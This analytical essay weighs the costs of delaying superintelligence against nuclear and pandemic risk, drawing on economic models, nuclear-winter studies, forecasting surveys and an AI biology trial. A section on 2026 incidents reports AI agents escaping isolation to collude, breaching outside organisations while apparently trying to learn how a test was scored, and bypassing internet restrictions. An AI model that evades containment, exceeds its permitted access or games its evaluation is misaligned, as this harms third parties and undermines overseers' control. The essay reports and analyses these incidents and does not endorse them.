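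### The price of a ten-year delay

AI might speed up vaccine design and spot outbreaks earlier. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds that a superintelligence with the right aims could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war.

Suppose nuclear war and pandemics together have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would reduce that to zero. The chance of extinction during a ten-year delay is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by about two percentage points, or somewhat less if that risk starts high. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone today, the delay must bring that below 8.2%. If the chance is 50%, reaching about 49% is enough, because in half the cases where war or a pandemic ended humanity during the delay, AI would have done so anyway.

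| Yearly extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics | Share that AI would remove | Cost of a ten-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 9.6 |
| 0.2% | All | 2.0 |
| 0.2% | Half | 1.0 |
| 0.004% | All | 0.04 |

The last row is for someone who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 0.2% a year but thinks only one in fifty such catastrophes would kill everyone. For them, almost any improvement in AI safety would justify the wait.

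The value of the delay depends just as much on the speed of safety research. The delay breaks even if research removes about a fiftieth of the remaining AI risk each year. If research removes a tenth each year, a 10% risk falls to 3.5% over the decade and the delay is clearly worthwhile. At a hundredth each year, the risk falls only to 9% and the delay does more harm than good.

According to McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying AI tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it otherwise. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but if the risk from AI is large and never falls, that gives no reason to wait exactly ten years. Delay could even make AI more dangerous, because if chips keep improving during a pause, developers may advance AI suddenly when it ends.

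### How long to wait

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, models when humanity should launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers lower it. If the other dangers have a yearly risk b, and safety work cuts the AI risk at a yearly rate s, humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to b/(b + s). With b at 0.2% and s at 10%, that threshold is about 2%, which would take about 16 years to reach from a starting risk of 10%.

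A government mainly concerned with its own survival might accept more danger. If it saw a 1% yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war, it would launch the AI once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making AI just safe enough for such a government to use. But if the government would have launched the AI at 9% anyway, a technique that cuts the risk to 5% makes everyone safer.

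Binder also finds that if the other dangers never fall below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch a superintelligence however dangerous it is, because otherwise extinction is certain in the end. This assumes that only superintelligence can make the world safe.

### Counting only people alive today

In a recent paper, Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing. The paper does not consider future generations.

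In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

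Launching immediately or never are not the only options, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay if safety research keeps reducing the risk.

| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

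A long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow. The best delay also depends on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% annually changes the best delay from none to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay is again none.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, and so lives 40 more years on average. But the actual toll is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The share is this low because most people alive today are decades away from old age, and it will rise slowly as they get older. Replacing 2.5% with 1% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk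 that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to more than eight years.

Counting future generations changes the answer even more. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives no delay, or about two years with the lower death rate. Binder's rule, which considers only whether humanity survives in the long run, gives 16 years. Bostrom's result depends mainly on ordinary deaths, which don't affect Binder's because they don't end humanity. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could be best for future generations if they reduce existential risk.

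In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared ignoring future people to being willing to kill others to save oneself. Another pointed out that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which adding up years of life leaves out. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete ethics, but that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about governments, but one that cares even slightly about humanity's future should wait longer than the paper's tables suggest.

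He advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn most during the pause, because they could test the actual system. This assumes that the system is safe to test. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and a more capable system might do irreversible damage during one.

### Jones on growth and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. His model assumes, for illustration, that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. The best decision depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

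Suppose using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use AI at all in either case.

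Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In a second model, where the danger comes all at once, the more cautious people would accept a risk of 4.9% for faster growth alone, but 29% if AI also halved the death rate. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because future generations would live longer too.

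Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many people disagree. His model also leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations. His work therefore supports taking some risks with AI while also spending on safety.

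### Protection from narrower systems

People may be able to get much of the protection without superintelligence. As Jones notes, AI already helps researchers discover drugs and work out the shapes of proteins. A program that designs vaccines does not need to be able to run a company or outwit a government. If such tools halved the risk from nuclear war and pandemics, delaying superintelligence for ten years would add one percentage point of risk instead of two. Bostrom accepts a similar point about ageing, that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if narrower AI produced an effective treatment.

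Narrower AI systems would do less to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it's unclear how superintelligence would end that risk either. Leaders could ignore its advice, and a superintelligence that could overrule them would have the kind of power that makes it dangerous.

Supporters of faster AI development can reply that some narrower systems also help attackers. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise tensions enough to start a major war. Pausing at that point could leave people facing these new dangers without the best defences.

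### Staying ahead of China

Even a government that saw good reasons to wait might refuse because of its rivals. President Trump has said so. In mid-September 2026 he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping later that month, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

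After the meeting, Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead over China of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump sounded more cautious at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to be "very careful" in managing its "bad elements". In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" instead of "globalist". Opposing only "globalist" rules would leave room for strict American ones. He has also accepted limited guardrails, including a channel for AI incidents and human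 involvement in military decisions.

The Chinese government has not offered to slow down either. When reporters asked about Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

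Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. Mint reports that the country's internet regulator has stressed the need to watch for AI escaping human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety in November.

### What a lead is for

The best case for keeping a lead in AI comes from people who want to use it to slow down. Amodei wants slower development, but he also wants to keep restricting chip sales to China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Bostrom explains that a developer who is ahead can use some or all of the lead to take precautions. Such a pause requires no new international authority and is unlikely to become a permanent ban, because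 it ends when a rival catches up.

Suppose an American project has a 10% chance of killing everyone if its developers take their time and 15% if they rush, while a less careful rival's project has a 20% chance. If the Americans stop, the risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the rival carries on. Rushing is safer than stopping only if the rival is more than 75% likely to carry on, even assuming that the Americans are sure to win. Taking their time is always safer than rushing, but they can do it only if their lead is long enough.

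A lead makes people safer only if the country ahead uses it to take more care, and a president who rejects brakes on AI is not promising to do that. A national lead may not help much if the nearest rival is another American company. Bostrom puts the gap between the top developers at a few months. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason to hurry. A year's lead over China would allow a year of caution only if something stopped American companies from racing each other, and the obvious candidate is American regulation.

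Trying to stay ahead could also give a rival government reason to speed up and to distrust safety proposals, if it sees the effort as an attempt to contain its country. *Global Times* treated Amodei's proposals as an attempt to contain China. The argument also assumes that the leader is the careful one, which is harder to believe after the Hugging Face attack. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first. The argument for a lead is strongest if the main danger is a hostile government using AI that it controls.

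### Evidence that would decide

The most useful evidence would show how fast safety research lowers the risk from AI. In the first calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if a 10% risk falls by at least a fiftieth each year. Researchers could check whether each new generation of models is harder to provoke into serious misbehaviour, and whether tests predict how models behave after release. Falling rates of misbehaviour would be weak evidence if models were also getting better at hiding it.

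Better estimates of the chance that nuclear war or a pandemic would kill everyone would also help, since the harm from delaying AI depends on that chance. Trials of narrower AI systems would help too. If those systems sharply reduced the time needed to detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine, there would be less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

The strategic argument can be tested by how those in the lead behave. If a developer repeatedly held back its best system while rivals were still behind, that would show that a lead can give a developer time to be careful. The United States could also offer China a short slowdown that both sides could verify. If China refused or cheated, the case for staying ahead would be stronger, and if it complied, much of the reason for racing would disappear.

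## How likely is each danger to end civilisation?

How much harm delaying AI could do depends partly on how likely nuclear war or a pandemic is to kill everyone. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly. Physics and history give some idea of how many people each danger could kill, and forecasters have estimated the chance that it will. Most of their forecasts are about a global catastrophe or extinction. Hardly anyone has tried to forecast civilisational collapse, which lies somewhere between the two.

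### The weapons that exist

Nine countries held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

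The world total of nuclear warheads has usually fallen each year since the end of the Cold War, because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects it to start rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the usable stockpile had already grown by about 130 warheads in a year. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, though even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile.

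In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. This could be evidence that leaders hold back in a crisis, or that nuclear-armed states have become more willing to bomb each other.

### Famine after a nuclear war

In 2022 a group that included the climate scientist Alan Robock estimated how many people would starve in a nuclear winter. They ran models of the climate, crops and fisheries with six different amounts of soot, then calculated how many people each country could still feed. The five smaller amounts come from imagined wars between India and Pakistan. The largest comes from an imagined war whose targets include the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

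| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

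Calories from the main crops fell by 7% in the mildest case and by about 90% in the worst. The last column assumes that international trade in food stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country keeps as many people alive as it can on minimum rations while everyone else starves. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. So the same war and weather could starve 2.5 billion people or nobody, depending on what the survivors did. Equal sharing seems very unlikely after a nuclear war, but a complete end to trade is also an extreme assumption.

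The study used 2010 population figures, totalling 6.7 billion people in the countries it covered, so even in the worst case food would remain for more than a billion. Australia and New Zealand would do best, because wheat would still grow there, though they could expect many refugees. The estimates leave out fallout and wrecked infrastructure in the countries at war. They support calling nuclear war a possible global catastrophe, and perhaps a cause of collapse, but they don't describe extinction.

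In the worst case, a nuclear war would directly kill 360 million people, well short of the 10% of the world's population that defines a global catastrophe. Nuclear war is therefore much more likely to reach that threshold if nuclear winter is real, although the breakdown of trade and medicine could kill a great many people without it.

### How high the soot would go

Soot does lasting damage only if it reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Strong sunlight heats black smoke, which makes it rise higher. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock and colleagues made the modern case that a small nuclear war could put soot in the stratosphere. They modelled an attack on subtropical cities with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, which together hold less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, and found years of cooling and reduced rainfall.

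Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They found no nuclear winter. Any clear effect on global temperature ended within five years and was much smaller than in the earlier work.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compares this result with a 2014 study by Robock's side. The two studies use the same climate model and begin with fairly similar amounts of soot, 5 million tonnes in the 2014 study and about 3.7 million in Reisner's. In the 2014 study, the soot starts roughly 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, and most of it reaches the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In Reisner's simulation, most of the soot stays below 9 kilometres, where rain removes 78% of it in two months. When Reisner's team placed the soot where the 2014 study had,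 they got similar cooling. The two sides therefore largely agree about how soot at high altitude would affect the climate, but disagree about how cities burn.

By the usual criteria, a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column, needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Reisner's team simulated a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to target a foreign city. Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the suburb had less than 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, under a tenth of what they had assumed for any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas. They also objected that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours, and that the model left out the extra lift smoke gets when moisture condenses in the rising air.

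Reisner's team then added fuel. Four grams roughly doubled the soot, but 72 grams increased it only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The team also said it had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the burned fuel turned into soot. If both corrections are right, even the densest fuel would produce only 0.2 to 2.2 million tonnes. The team admitted that it had simulated a large spread-out fire instead of a firestorm. It thought a firestorm unlikely in concrete cities, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames.

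A third group simulated both kinds of fire. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found no global effect if the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. If they burned 16 grams and behaved like Second World War firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

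Wildfires offer a partial test of Robock's models. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere after sunlight heated it, as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. They show that smoke can rise this way, but not how much smoke a burning city would produce.

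Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting a policy that benefits them, since a country cannot credibly threaten a first strike if it would freeze along with its victim. His suspicion is reasonable, but it does not fit the Livermore result well. Many of the scientists who expect nuclear winter have a motive too, because they hope their findings will discourage a first strike. Experiments on whether modern building materials burn would be better evidence than either side's motives.

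Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout and did not say how much cooling a given war would cause. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and what they would emit, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. It also judged that a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it.

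That finding matters for the worst case in the table, which uses 4,400 warheads, more than all the world's deployed warheads in January 2026. The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000. If soot is proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would still produce about 68 million tonnes, more than in the case that leaves 2.5 billion people without food. The actual amount could be lower, because many warheads would hit missile silos and bases instead of cities, or higher, because the attackers might hit the densest cities first.

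Reisner estimates that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. A war between Russia and the United States could easily reach that number, so his doubts apply mainly to nuclear winter after a small war. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### What plagues have done

Disease has a much longer record of mass killing than nuclear weapons. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The influenza deaths were 3% to 6% of a world population of about 1.8 billion, while COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of everyone then alive, which would make it one of the very few events in history to reach the forecasters' threshold for a catastrophe.

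Europe's institutions survived the Black Death. After 1492, however, smallpox and other imported diseases, together with conquest, destroyed entire states in the Americas. Disease can therefore help to end a civilisation when nobody has immunity and an enemy is nearby, but it has never done so everywhere at once.

Several things have limited natural plagues. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing people quickly often hinders spread because the dead and the bedridden meet few others. Some germs are both deadly and contagious, as smallpox was, but this tendency makes the worst combinations rarer. People's immune systems also differ, so some people survive almost any infection, and frightened people avoid each other. Plagues also leave farms and power stations intact for survivors to use.

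Engineering could weaken some of these limits. A designer can combine properties that evolution would not, and an attacker can release a disease in several places before anyone notices the first outbreak. But once the disease was spreading, it would evolve and might become milder.

Killing everyone with a disease would still be very hard. In the standard model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 3, about 94% catch it. Even if the disease killed all of them, some 480 million of today's eight billion people would escape infection. If R is 10, about 360,000 would escape. The model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, so in reality isolated groups would add to these numbers. The calculation shows that causing a collapse would be much easier than killing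 everyone. It doesn't prove extinction impossible, because somebody determined to kill everyone could try again, and an animal host could carry the disease to remote places.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 show

AI has no comparable death toll, so the closest thing to direct evidence is a set of 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission.

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

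At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model published malicious code that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

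These cases settle some earlier disputes by showing that AI agents can break into real companies and work together in large numbers without being told to, and that leading laboratories can fail to contain them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. But the laboratories had set many of these agents to practise hacking, and nobody has shown that any of them had power as a goal in itself. The agents killed no one, and the companies stopped them. The incidents provide very little evidence about whether a much stronger system could defeat governments, which extinction would require.

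These incidents should still change people's estimates somewhat. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that powerful AI systems will resist human control, and thought such incidents were twice as likely if that was true. After the incidents, they should raise their estimate to about 18%. Someone who thought careless testing would produce such incidents either way should hardly change their estimate.

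### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of all three dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split roughly evenly between experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-future events.

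*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked alone, then in teams of people with similar backgrounds, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

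*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, from any cause, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are best read as a record of informed opinion at that time. The Institute later checked forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened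 that July.

That mistake casts more doubt on the early odds than on those for 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.1% by 2100. Their figures for nuclear war were 0.5%, 1.8% and 4%, so they expected the nuclear danger to stay fairly steady and nearly all the AI danger to come after 2030. If AI is decades ahead of what they expected, some of the later danger belongs in this decade, but the total by 2100 might not be much higher.

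### Later surveys and Ord's odds

In spring 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Over a thousand years, and counting outcomes such as a large fall in population, their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

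The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence might arrive, under a demanding definition, but not of how dangerous it would be. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked people who publish at the main AI conferences how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Scher and colleagues note that 38% gave it at least 10%. They also quote Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

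Toby Ord's odds in *The Precipice* are probably the most widely quoted. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said the nuclear danger had risen, but he did not replace the odds in the book.

| Who and when | Event | Horizon | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI |
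|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 0.55% | 1% | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| AI sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | – | – | 0.12% |
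| People worried about AI, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | – | – | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, if AI surpasses people at every task | None | – | – | 5% |

The groups' figures are medians. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1%, slightly higher than their figure for engineered ones. Ord put the existential risk from natural pandemics at one in ten thousand.

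### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different events. Ord's one in six is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which can leave people alive. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats it as a chance of extinction by 2100 and calls it 16 times the superforecasters' figure. Ord's estimate also covers a hundred years, against the tournament's 78, but this makes little difference. At a constant yearly rate, his figure would be about 13% over 78 years. The AI researchers' 5% applies only if AI surpasses people at everything, so anyone who doubts that it will should give a lower figure.

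The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who already fear AI are more likely to spend a career studying its dangers, so a panel of experts on those dangers may start out more worried than other well-informed people. Superforecasters earned that title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts about a century. The two groups "might both be wrong", as Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's authors, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

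Nobody gets useful feedback on such forecasts. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.05%, roughly what the superforecasters' 4% implies, the world had a 96% chance of getting through eighty years without one. At twice the risk, the chance was 92%, so eighty years without such a war barely helps distinguish between the two estimates. Even at 1% a year, the chance was 45%.

Prize money can't easily fix this, because no one could collect it after correctly predicting extinction. The organisers could reward participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, but that mainly encourages them to learn each other's opinions.

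### Which rankings hold up

Superforecasters, experts and Ord all rank AI first for extinction, though Ord's figures cover more than extinction. "The Extinction Tournament" suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The forecasts fit that explanation. Dividing the superforecasters' probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction, and about 2% for a nuclear one. The experts' figures give 25% and 7%. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the gap between AI and nuclear weapons is large in both groups.

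It is less certain which danger ranks second. Experts and Ord rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war, but superforecasters rank them below it. The experts' figures imply that one in three engineered catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, while the superforecasters' figures imply one in eighty. The experts' ratio looks high, given how many people escape infection in the standard epidemic model.

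The two groups disagree about which danger is most likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters give nuclear war a 4% chance and AI 2.1%, while experts give AI 12% and nuclear war 8%. On the superforecasters' estimates, which danger has the larger expected death toll depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If it typically killed 10% of humanity, AI would have a slightly larger expected toll because of its greater chance of killing everyone. If it killed more than about 14%, nuclear war would have the larger toll. On the experts' estimates, AI has the larger toll in both cases.

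The superforecasters and experts agreed that AI is the most likely cause of extinction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups were not independent. They had heard many of the same arguments about superintelligence, and some had read the same few books. If those arguments are wrong, everyone who relied on them made the same mistake. Nuclear war would then rank first in the superforecasters' estimates, and engineered pandemics in the experts'.

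The ranking could also change if collapse is counted as well as extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, if more than about one in ten nuclear catastrophes destroyed organised society everywhere, nuclear war would be more likely to end civilisation than AI is to kill everyone. On the experts' figures, the fraction would have to exceed one in three. AI could also cause a collapse without killing everyone, which would raise both thresholds. Past bombings are a poor guide to that fraction, because Hiroshima's survivors rebuilt their city with help from a country that was still functioning.

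## How AI changes the nuclear and biological dangers

Forecasters usually give AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics separate probabilities, but AI could make the other two more or less likely, and even modest changes would matter. In 2022, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and engineered pandemics 0.8%. If AI raised the nuclear risk by a quarter, it would add one percentage point, which is more than the entire risk they assigned to engineered pandemics. The pandemic risk would equal the nuclear risk if AI increased it fivefold.

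Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest checking claims about how AI changes these dangers by dividing the route to disaster into six steps: AI contributes to something hazardous, the hazard causes harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. Most of the evidence about AI and biology concerns the first step, and there is even less evidence about AI and nuclear war.

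### Help for novices

The best evidence on whether AI could help an amateur make a virus comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

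On the main test, four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.6.

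Small advantages at each task could compound into a large one. If AI independently made each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But the same analysis estimated that AI made success at the three core tasks together only 1.3 times as likely. AI helped most with growing cells, which over half of the group without AI managed anyway. It helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials and beginners could not spot the errors.

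Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models were from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that the AI of 2025 did not give amateurs the skills of virologists, but weak evidence about what the AI of late 2026 can do.

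### Experts and open models

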